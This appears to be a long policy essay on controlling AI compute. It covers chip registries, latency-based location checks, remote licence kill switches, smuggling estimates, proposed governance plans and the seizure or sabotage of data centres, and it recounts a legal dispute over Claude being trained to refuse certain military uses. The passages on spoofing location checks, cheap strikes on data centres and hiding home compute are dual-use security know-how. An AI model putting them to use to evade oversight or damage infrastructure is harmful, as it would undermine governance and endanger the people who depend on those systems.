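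Access to AI chips can be restricted because a chip is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time, whereas model weights can be copied without taking the original. However, a chip's owner can rent it to a customer on another continent, so an inspector who knows where a chip is may not know who is using it.

Compute is quantifiable because anyone with the right equipment can measure how fast a chip works. US export rules score a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The score doesn't show what the chip is computing.

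The concentrated supply chain is probably the most useful of these properties to a would-be monopolist, because they would need to control only a few companies. The main exception is China, which has its own chip designers and fabs, although they still need foreign equipment for the most advanced chips.

### Registering chips and checking customers

A registry is the simplest control. Fabs would report each chip they make, buyers would report what they bought and where they put it, and anyone who resold a chip would report the new owner. Inspectors would visit to count the chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of this kind, which remains a proposal. Export licensing already exists, but it covers chips going to particular foreign buyers, so it doesn't apply to an American company that buys chips for an American data centre.

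Customer checks work much as they do in banking. The seller has to find out who the buyer is, whether a forbidden company owns it, and who will rent the chips from it. The last check is the hardest, because a buyer can pass every check and later take on a customer who would have failed them. Some checks are already required for licensed sales to China. Nvidia has also begun asking neoclouds, newer cloud firms that mainly rent out AI chips, for assurances that restricted companies won't use the chips remotely.

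### Finding out where a chip is

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, so that the Commerce Department could audit where their chips were. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, a Chinese-language news report, explains that the software is a small program on the customer's server that sends information about the chips to an Nvidia cloud service. It is neither a GPS receiver in the chip nor a remote off switch.

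According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system judges location partly by how long messages take to arrive. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets an answer after 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 500 km each way. The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, but not in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, because an answer from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A dishonest operator can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the answer arrive sooner.

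The test works only if the answer comes from the chip being tested, and an operator who controls the server might be able to have a different chip answer instead. This would be much harder if each chip signed its answers with a secret key stored inside it. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites in person after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply.

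The software covered more than 100,000 chips at the time of Nvidia's November announcement, probably less than 1% of the world's AI chips. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspecting facilities, having companies attest to where their chips are, and having the chips respond to location signals. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's own representatives had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. Still, its November announcement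 suggests that at least the weaker forms of tracking are feasible.

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed sources who said congressional leaders had agreed by early December to include the bill in the annual defence package. Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed that year's.

### Limits built into the chips

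Knowing where a chip is doesn't let a government control what the chip does. Sastry and colleagues discuss several ways to build that control into the hardware, but for AI chips in general use, all of them are still proposals.

One option is to limit how fast chips can communicate with each other. Suppose each chip can exchange data at full speed with 63 others but only slowly with the rest. A group of 64 could run a very large model for many customers, but a training run on 100,000 chips would spend most of its time waiting for data. The owner could run models on the chips but not easily train a frontier model. Methods for training over slow connections, such as DiLoCo, would make this limit less effective.

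Chips could also be controlled remotely. In one version, each chip would need a digital licence, signed with an authority's secret key, and would slow down or stop when the licence expired. The authority could slow or stop a smuggled chip by not renewing its licence, without having to find the chip or send it a command. This would be a much stronger control than an export ban, but the authority would have to protect the key. A thief who obtained it could issue unlimited licences, and a saboteur who destroyed it could eventually stop all the chips that depended on it.

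Several authorities could instead share control, which Sastry and colleagues list as one way to prevent risky training runs. If a run needs signatures from three authorities, any one of them can block it. Whether the system helps a monopolist therefore depends heavily on who holds the keys and whether the authorities' own data centres have to obey the same rules.

### How the existing controls have held

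The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the controls in October 2023, then partly loosened them in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department reviews applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them. The rule covers chips with a processing performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer B200, which scores about 36,000, does not.

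To get a licence under this policy, a seller must show that American customers won't wait longer for their chips. The Chinese buyer must secure the site and screen remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of its shipments to American customers. In the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announcement, Kessler said that H200 sales on these terms would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". But by early December, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s.

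Many chips reached China without a licence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with computing power equal to 660,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing power.

Epoch AI estimated how many chips were smuggled into China in two ways. The first method started with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or left legal channels, equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s. Epoch then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China, and undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators find about a quarter of diverted chips, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. This gave a central estimate of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each one sells,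 then added chips that buyers smuggle in for themselves, and gave about 700,000. The two estimates roughly agree, but both depend on guesses about undetected smuggling.

Two cases account for nearly 90% of known alleged chip smuggling. In one, the US Justice Department charged several employees of the American server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through another company. Prosecutors explicitly claim that $510 million worth reached China, but Epoch AI reads the indictment as implying that at least half of the total did. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud firm in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither case has been proved. Smaller cases include a plea deal involving a company called Hao Global, which covers 1,776 H100s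 believed to have reached China, and an allegation that one student smuggled six older chips.

These cases suggest that the weakness lies mostly after the first sale. Nvidia could see the apparent gap at Megaspeed by comparing deliveries with a count of the machines, as a registry would. In the Supermicro case, the alleged front company appeared to be a real customer. Location checks would have made both schemes harder, but the checks would have had to continue for years after delivery.

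Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries instead of smuggling them. US rules generally allowed this, and Epoch AI's estimate doesn't include these rentals. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the department will restrict shipments to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Chinese companies have rented chips. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that the department wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the export controls.

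Two more bills in the defence package would add to the controls. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips like the B200 for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would further restrict China's access to the machines it needs to make its own chips. The United States would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then apply the machine controls directly to foreign companies. American companies supply only part of this equipment, so the US government can't restrict it quietly or entirely on its own.

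The controls have probably limited the scale of China's computing power much more than its access to AI. If 660,000 H100s were a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's, China had about 9% of the world total. That is small for a country with several leading AI developers, although Beijing's own restrictions on imported chips may have contributed. Those developers have still trained models only months behind the American frontier and given many of them away. A leak of several hundred thousand chips is more than enough to train such models. But it may matter very little to an elite that only wants to have many more copies of an AI than its rivals.

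### Two safety plans with different limits

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a joint American and Chinese scheme in which chip factories would sell only to licensed customers and auditors from both countries would visit the factories and data centres.

Finding the chips already in use would be harder. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group thinks large data centres are hard to hide and investigators could find most of the remaining chips through sales records. It estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The two countries would then move almost all chips to licensed data centres where each could check what the other was doing. The group thinks the monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years, though the scenario allows for cruder off switches until then. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has recommended grants to organisations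 developing the monitoring technology.

The 98.5% estimate looks hard to meet given the amount of smuggling. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's total at the end of 2025, twice the share that Plan A expects to miss. Sales records for those chips may end at a front company in Singapore or Malaysia. Many are probably in large data centres that inspectors could find if China cooperated, but China would have the most reason to hide the chips that the United States knew least about. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, though a larger hidden share would presumably shorten that time.

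The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for stopping the development of superhuman AI, defends the limit of about eight unmonitored H100s per person. It does not claim to know that eight is the right number, but it prefers a low limit because it argues that everyone would die if the limit were too high, whereas some people would lose interesting projects if it were too low. It also supports a ban on AI research, because researchers might otherwise discover methods that need too few chips for monitors to notice.

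Eight H100s usually fit in one server. Their 640 GB of memory can hold a model with a trillion weights at 4 bits each. Running at 30% of full speed, they would do about 8 × 10²² FLOP a year, slightly more than it took to train INTELLECT-1. At that rate, they would need about 6,500 years to match the training run for xAI's Grok 4. Their owner could therefore run a very capable model that someone else had published, but could not come close to training one.

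| What the plan would restrict | Plan A | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| A few AI chips in private hands | Chips go to registered, inspected data centres | About eight unmonitored H100s per person |
| Training of frontier models | Allowed below a shared limit, which rises over time | Opposed altogether |
| Open-weight models | Large companies may not train new ones after 2030 | No exception to the opposition to new models |
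| Research | Companies must publish their methods | Banned |
| Phones and laptops | No limit unless their total computing power roughly doubles | No separate limit proposed |

Hobbyists have less freedom to own AI chips under Plan A, but companies can do far more with them. The two plans differ most over research. Plan A's rule on publishing methods is meant to let any company with similar computing power build a similar model. *total research transparency would be nice* calls this openness central to the plan because it lets countries see what others are doing, discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it. Openness could also make the chip controls obsolete sooner. If a published method let someone train a dangerous model on a few dozen chips, inspectors would have to search for very small installations, and tracing 98.5% of chips would no longer be enough.

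### The same controls in the hands of a monopolist

If a president or a small group of officials wanted exclusive access and already had Plan A's controls, they could keep the licences, the registry and the off switch but exempt their own project from the training limit. They could also keep the ban on new open-weight models and drop the requirement to publish research. Every competitor would still operate legally, under what looked like the same safety rules, but would fall further behind.

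A group that controlled licences for new AI chips could gain an enormous advantage in computing power without seizing existing chips, though this would take longer than the few months that separate a leading developer from its competitors. If sales of AI computing power keep growing about 2.5-fold a year, as they have since 2024, the world's total stock will grow at roughly the same rate. A group that controlled all new chips for n years would then control a share of 1 − 1/2.5ⁿ of the total, even if every older chip kept working. That share would be 60% after one year, 84% after two and 94% after three.

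Controlling who gets chips first would be easier still. The January 2026 rule limits one country's purchases to half of another's, and a different government could use the same kind of ratio against companies it disliked. In a shortage, it could make its rivals wait longest for chips without refusing to sell them any. In 2025 Congress considered a milder version, the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on chips that Nvidia might otherwise sell to China. Senator Jim Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against his bill, and Congress left it out of that year's defence package. Chipmakers make more money with many customers than with one, so a monopolist should expect strong opposition from them.

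The eight-chip limit would be even more useful to a monopolist if the people enforcing it could ignore it, because everyone else would have at most one server's worth of unmonitored chips and no right to do AI research. The proposal is intended to stop everyone from building superhuman AI, but somebody independent would have to inspect the enforcers to guarantee that they obeyed the ban too.

Under Plan A, two rival governments would inspect each other. An American faction would find it hard to exempt its own data centres while Chinese auditors were inside them, and a Chinese faction would have the same difficulty with American auditors. This safeguard is weaker when the two governments agree with each other. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the deal has no decision procedures. Without clear rules on who may raise the limit, grant an exemption or appeal against a shutdown, the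 people in office would decide, and the leaders of both countries might find it convenient to keep the best AI from everyone else.

Inspecting data centres would not reveal everything a government did with AI either. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed checks on mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. A government that let inspectors into its data centres might therefore still keep them away from its drones. That would leave in place the danger that worries Davidson most, a leader with obedient military robots.

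The controls would also miss chips sold before the off switches existed and, without China's cooperation, most chips that Chinese factories made for Chinese customers. A government might still achieve a near-monopoly at home, and citizens who feared that government would take little comfort in Chinese companies also having good AI.

### Authoritarian control or ordinary regulation

David Schneider-Joseph, who has advised the US government on AI chip export controls, thinks that severe controls on compute could lead to permanent authoritarian rule. He argues that, contrary to a common assumption, slowing AI down is not necessarily safer than letting it continue, because its safety depends on how governments do it. If they need very strict controls on a resource that everyone depends on, whoever runs those controls will be extremely powerful and may use that power to stay in office. He considers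 this especially dangerous while democracies are already weakening. He thinks a permanent tyranny could cause so much suffering that it might be worse than having no future at all.

He also argues against comparing chips with uranium. A government can monitor uranium closely to make sure that it goes into power stations instead of bombs, without knowing what people do with the electricity. But the same chip can be used for a hospital's software, a company's accounts or a dangerous training run, and he argues that inspectors would have to look at what users are doing to tell these apart. He spent months looking for a way to detect only the dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. He supports some export controls and customer checks, so his objection is to how far the controls go.

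Alexander doesn't name Schneider-Joseph, but he answers this kind of criticism in Astral Codex Ten's defence of Plan A. He compares chip rules to the American controls on Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register, accept inspections and protect their stock from thieves. These controls create a lot of paperwork and sometimes cause shortages, but they haven't turned the country into a dictatorship. He thinks Plan A would take the chip industry from a roughly average level of regulation to one of the heaviest, while most people would notice little beyond slightly higher prices. Nobody would search homes for old open-weight models, because the rules would apply to the companies training new ones.

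He also points out that banks already check their customers and report suspicious payments, and that governments added customer checks for chips in January 2026 with little public protest. The chip example is weaker than he suggests, because those checks apply to licences for exports to China and Macau, whereas Plan A would cover chips in every participating country. Still, he is probably right that counting chips in a few thousand large buildings does not require watching ordinary people.

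The comparison with Xanax understates how much power a chip regulator could have. An official who closes a Xanax factory can cause a shortage of one drug, but one who can stop AI chips remotely might be able to stop a newspaper, an opposition party and half the economy, if they all depend on AI by then. Schneider-Joseph's worry is therefore much more convincing for an off switch than for a registry. His privacy argument is also strongest against checks on what chips are computing. That argument would be much weaker if the AI Futures Project's monitoring technology could confirm the size and type of a training run without exposing customers' data, but the technology isn't ready yet.

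Alexander's best argument is that, without a plan, the current race will probably end with one company far ahead, sharing the gains with the most ambitious people in its government. Plan A tries to prevent this by having everyone stop at the same limit and by spreading chips and research. The AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035, under the plan, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. That would be much better than having one winner, even if the regulators had a lot of power.

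But he admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts that concentrate power, such as the ban on open-weight models, and leave out those that spread it, such as the duty to publish research. He expects many of the restrictions even if nobody adopts Plan A. The selective version would also be easier to pass. A government can ban new open-weight models with an order to a few companies, but to spread access it has to make those companies publish valuable secrets and let other countries have a share of the chips. The companies would fight these requirements much harder than the ban, and officials who wanted a monopoly would have no reason to insist on them.

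## Seizing or destroying computers by force

A registry of AI chips also shows where they are, so a government that decided licences weren't enough could send police or soldiers to those places. Most AI chips are in a few hundred large data centres, while many millions of weaker machines are in private homes. In either case the government would have to find the computers, get into the building, keep control of them and then use them. Using them is the hardest step with data centres, while finding them and getting inside are the hardest with homes.

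### Taking a large data centre

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the infrastructure behind frontier AI as huge, visible and expensive, and says regulators could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says satellite images would easily reveal an undeclared data centre.

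Getting into the sites is not much harder. A company's guards would be unlikely to fight soldiers, and most companies would probably open the door to a marshal with a court order. But the government would have to enter all of a company's sites at once. Otherwise, a company that heard about the first raid could send its model weights abroad, or delete them, before the second. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, it could copy a model as large as Kimi K3 to another site in about two minutes.

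A group that seized a data center would need electricity, cooling, spare parts and technicians to keep it running. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and hardware faults caused most of them. Soldiers guarding the site couldn't keep a training run like that going without technicians.

To use the company's own AI, the government also needs the weights in readable form. A careful company encrypts them on disk and keeps the keys on a separate system. The chips hold a readable copy only while they have power, so a raid that cuts the electricity destroys that copy. Even with the keys, the government would need the software that spreads the model over many chips, the passwords for the machines, and people who know how to run the system. A court could order the company to hand over keys and passwords, but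 it would be much harder to make several hundred researchers do good work for an employer they hadn't chosen, and they could resign.

But the government could erase the machines and install an open-weight model instead of using the company's. Kimi K3's weights fill about 20 H100s, so if each copy used 24, a site with 100,000 H100s could run about 4,000 copies, each serving many users at once. The model would be a few months behind the frontier, and the site would still need technicians. Seizure is therefore a fairly good way to run AI at scale, but it is unlikely to give a government sole possession of the best AI. A government that wants the best AI would usually do better to leave the company's staff in place and give them orders.

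### Destroying one is much easier

An attacker who only wants to stop a data centre doesn't need model weights, keys or willing staff. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes a visit to a large AI data centre in November 2024 with former special forces operators. One operator said a strike on a key component would cost less than $20,000. The site's head of security guessed that repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year, partly because some critical parts are on back-order for years. Harris and Harris conclude that an attack costing $20,000–30,000 could put a $2 billion site out of action for over six months.

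These are two people's estimates, and outsiders can't check them because the report blacks out the method. One operator said that simple, cheap additions to the building would block the cheapest versions of the attack. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too low, the attack would cost only about a thousandth as much as the site.

A government can shut down its own country's data centres even more easily by telling the power company to disconnect them, and it can reverse that decision later.

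Destroying other people's computers would help an elite only if it had computers of its own. Suppose a group owns 10% of the world's AI computing power. If it destroyed half of everyone else's, its share would rise to only about 18%. To own half of what remained, it would have to destroy nearly 90% of everyone else's. Copies of its rivals' model weights would survive on disks elsewhere, so the rivals could start again once they had new chips.

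### Taking machines from private homes

Capable computers in homes are hard to find because they look like ordinary gaming machines. Shops have records of some sales, but people resell their graphics cards, pay cash or build computers from old parts. A card running a language model uses about as much electricity as one running a demanding game. A model running offline sends no internet traffic that an investigator could notice.

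If ten million American homes have a good enough card and each search takes four officers four hours, searching them all would take 160 million officer-hours. A hundred thousand officers, which is most of federal law enforcement, would need about ten months if they did nothing else. That assumes the government already has the right ten million addresses and nobody moves a card before the officers arrive.

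Officers would also have to look for the models. A model small enough to run on one gaming card fits on a memory stick, and anyone who kept the file could run it again on the next card they bought.

The seized cards would be of little use to the government, which could buy new ones, all of the same kind, without raiding homes. The only good reason to take cards from homes would be to stop their owners from using them. A government with that aim would probably ban the machines, punish a few owners publicly and count on most of the others to obey, rather than search every home.

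### Radio in 1917 and Bitcoin in 2021

The United States did something similar with radio. On 6 April 1917, the day it entered the First World War, President Wilson ordered the Navy to take over the radio stations it needed and allowed it to close the others. The Navy took about fifty commercial shore stations and closed roughly half of them. Several thousand licensed amateurs also had to stop transmitting and receiving and take down their aerials. They were allowed to listen again from April 1919 and to transmit from that autumn. The commercial stations went back to their owners in March 1920. Before then, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress to make the Navy's control permanent, but amateurs and companies protested, and the bill failed.

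The government could enforce this ban because transmitters are easy to find. Their owners had needed a licence since 1912, so officials had a list of names and addresses. The aerials were visible from the street, and anyone with a direction finder can locate a transmitter while it is in use. Receivers needed no licence and gave off no signal, so people with hidden aerials could keep listening, and nobody knows how many did. A home computer running a model offline is much more like a receiver. Patriotism also helped in 1917, but a government that took computers for its own advantage couldn't count on that.

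China's ban on Bitcoin mining is a closer comparison, because it concerned computers. Miners earn bitcoins by running specialised computers that compete to solve numerical puzzles. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China had about three quarters of the world's mining power in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021. The government began its crackdown in May 2021, and provinces closed large mines over the following weeks. China's reported share fell to zero in July and August, but it was back at 22% in September and was still 21% the following January.

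The Cambridge researchers locate miners by the internet addresses from which they connect to mining pools, and only some pools share this data. A miner who connects through a foreign server appears to be abroad. The researchers thought many miners had kept working in secret, hiding their location at first and then growing less careful, so China's true share was probably never zero. The ban still closed the big, visible mines quickly, and the computing power of the whole Bitcoin network fell by about half. It had recovered by the end of the year, largely because owners had shipped their machines to other countries. The United States' share of the world's mining rose from about 17% in April to 35% in August.

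A fifth of the world's mining therefore survived a ban by one of the world's most powerful police states. Running AI at home should be easier to hide than mining, because a typical mining machine uses about 3 kilowatts day and night, several times as much as a gaming card, and has to stay online to earn anything. But training a frontier model is much harder to scatter than mining, which small groups can do in separate places because each machine's guesses are independent of the others'. A similar ban on AI would probably stop frontier training within the country and leave a lot of people secretly running models they already had.

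### What American law allows

Congress has given the president several powers over private industry, but none of them clearly covers taking over an AI company.

| Law | What the president may do | Main difficulty for seizing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act of 1950, Title I | Make companies fill government orders first, and allocate scarce goods | Includes no general power to take over a plant |
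| Selective Service Act of 1948, section 18 | Take over a plant that refuses certain compulsory orders for the armed forces | Covers "articles or materials", which may not include a model |
| Communications Act of 1934, section 706 | Close or take over radio stations in an emergency, and wire communication facilities in a war or threat of war | A data centre that trains models may not be a communication facility |

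The Defense Production Act originally let the president requisition property as well, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. The act still gives the government strong power over a company that sells to the public. However, the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a compulsory order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if the supplier makes the item only for its own use and has sold none for two years. An AI company could argue that its usage policy is a regular term of sale, and that a secret in-house model is an item for its own use. These arguments are untested, and the department could change its rules.

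A president who seizes computers without a statute authorising it risks losing in court, as Truman did over steel mills. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills before a strike could close them. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown v. Sawyer* that Truman had no power to seize the mills. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it.

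Courts now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes. A president who seized data centres would therefore try to justify the seizure under one of the laws in the table, most likely by declaring a threat of war and invoking the Communications Act. Judges might reject that reading of the law, but they often defer to presidents on national security. Truman eventually lost, but he held the mills for 55 days, and a seizure of that length could last more than half as long as a leading developer's head start over open-weight models.

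The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use, which makes seizure expensive but doesn't prevent it. At about $30,000 per H100, all the computing power that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had at the end of 2025 would cost up to $120 billion, a small part of the federal budget of about $7 trillion. The owners would also want payment for the weights and the lost business. Destruction may cost the government less. In *United States v. Caltex*, also in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed oil companies nothing for terminals the army had blown up in Manila to keep them from the Japanese.

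Homes have stronger protection. Under the Fourth Amendment, officers normally need a warrant that describes the place and the things they are looking for, and a judge must find good reason to expect those things there. A warrant for every house with a gaming computer would fail this test. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 also forbids the army to enforce civilian law unless Congress or the Constitution allows it. The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops against a rebellion or where ordinary law enforcement has broken down.

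These limits might matter a lot to the soldiers and officials that a group already planning a coup would need, even though the group itself would not care much about them. If plotters win by convincing soldiers that everyone else has accepted them, as Singh argues, a court ruling against a seizure gives the soldiers a reason to doubt that everyone has.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic rather than seizing its computers. It had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses", and Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

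The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts. On 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

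Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

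The Pentagon already had a working copy of the model, so it had little to seize. Once Anthropic delivers a model for the Pentagon's systems, it can't see the prompts, change the model or switch it off, and it has no technical means of enforcing its terms of use. The Pentagon could have broken those terms without Anthropic noticing, although the model might have refused some requests because of its training. But the Pentagon couldn't seize the next model, because Anthropic would still have to train it.

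As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, Hegseth had made two designations under different laws. Courts have disagreed about them. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked one on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them, and that nothing in the record supported the fear that the company would sabotage its own model. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

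The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in this case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, while the law in the California case is about sabotage by "an adversary". Two of the three judges in Washington held that Anthropic had manipulated its product by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motive. By then the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could tamper with a model after delivering it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On the majority's reading, the government could probably exclude almost any AI developer from defence work,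 because nearly all of them train their models to refuse some requests.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

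The best argument for the Pentagon is that an army has to know its equipment will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that Lin paid too little attention to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason to forbid a contractor to use Claude for work unrelated to the military. Seventeen former security officials, quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, warned that the appeal ruling lets governments "punish any company that falls out of favor".

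The Pentagon's pressure didn't make Anthropic give in. Anthropic went to court, and told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The government meanwhile banned a model that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities", and by April officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos. But Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other companies had never raised such concerns, and within hours of the ban OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. A leader who wants military AI with few restrictions doesn't have to seize it from an unwilling company if a willing one has something nearly as good. This also makes it hard for any single company to prevent a coup by refusing.

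### Attacks across borders

A president who took over every data centre in the United States would have no authority over those in China. The president could give orders to American companies that own data centres in Malaysia or the Gulf, but the governments there control the land, the electricity and the police. Chinese developers could keep training models and publishing the weights for people everywhere to download. Owners could also send their next chips to a safer country, as the Bitcoin miners did with their machines. To stop other states from having good AI, a government would have to attack them or threaten to.

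Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that such threats already prevent any state from gaining a monopoly. A country that tries to build AI far better than anyone else's could lose control of it, endangering every country, or keep control and gain the power to dominate its rivals. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

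The rivals would begin with espionage. If that wasn't enough, they could secretly spoil a training run by corrupting data or making chips fail more often, then openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also think a country couldn't protect itself by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still do damage. To keep the threats from leading to war, they recommend that states make clear in advance what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and let each other inspect them.

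If this is right, no state could keep vastly superior AI to itself for long, even if no private person owned a capable computer. One problem is that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, and the leading companies replace their best models every few months. A rival would have to decide which model it could not tolerate, and it might act too late or attack a harmless project. Inspections would help if both sides allowed them.

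Sabotage also only delays a project. If repairs take six months to a year, the victim can then restart with the same methods and whatever weights it has saved. A company that trains one model across a dozen sites is also harder to stop with a single attack. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that sabotage is easy to hide because training runs often go wrong by themselves, but a country that mistakes sabotage for bad luck won't be deterred by it. An open attack is a clearer warning, but against a nuclear power it could start the war that everyone wanted to avoid, so the most believable threats are those that would do the least damage.

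In March 2026, during the conflict with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had damaged three of its data centres in the Gulf, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. It advised customers to move their work to other regions. The strikes confirm that large data centres are vulnerable to air attack. They don't show that a country would start a conflict to stop an AI project, because these sites provided ordinary cloud services and the attacks were part of a wider war.

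The plan also wouldn't do much for people outside the great powers. Hendrycks and colleagues want states that threaten each other to also cooperate in keeping advanced chips from terrorists and small hostile states. They don't propose taking computers from ordinary people, but if the plan worked, a few governments would watch each other closely and together decide who else could build powerful AI.

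### Would the government take over the AI companies?

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI means AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. He thought that once officials understood AGI to be the most important military technology in the world, leaving it to a start-up would seem absurd. The companies might work for the government under contract, as aircraft makers do, rather than being confiscated, and their leading researchers might work in a secure location.

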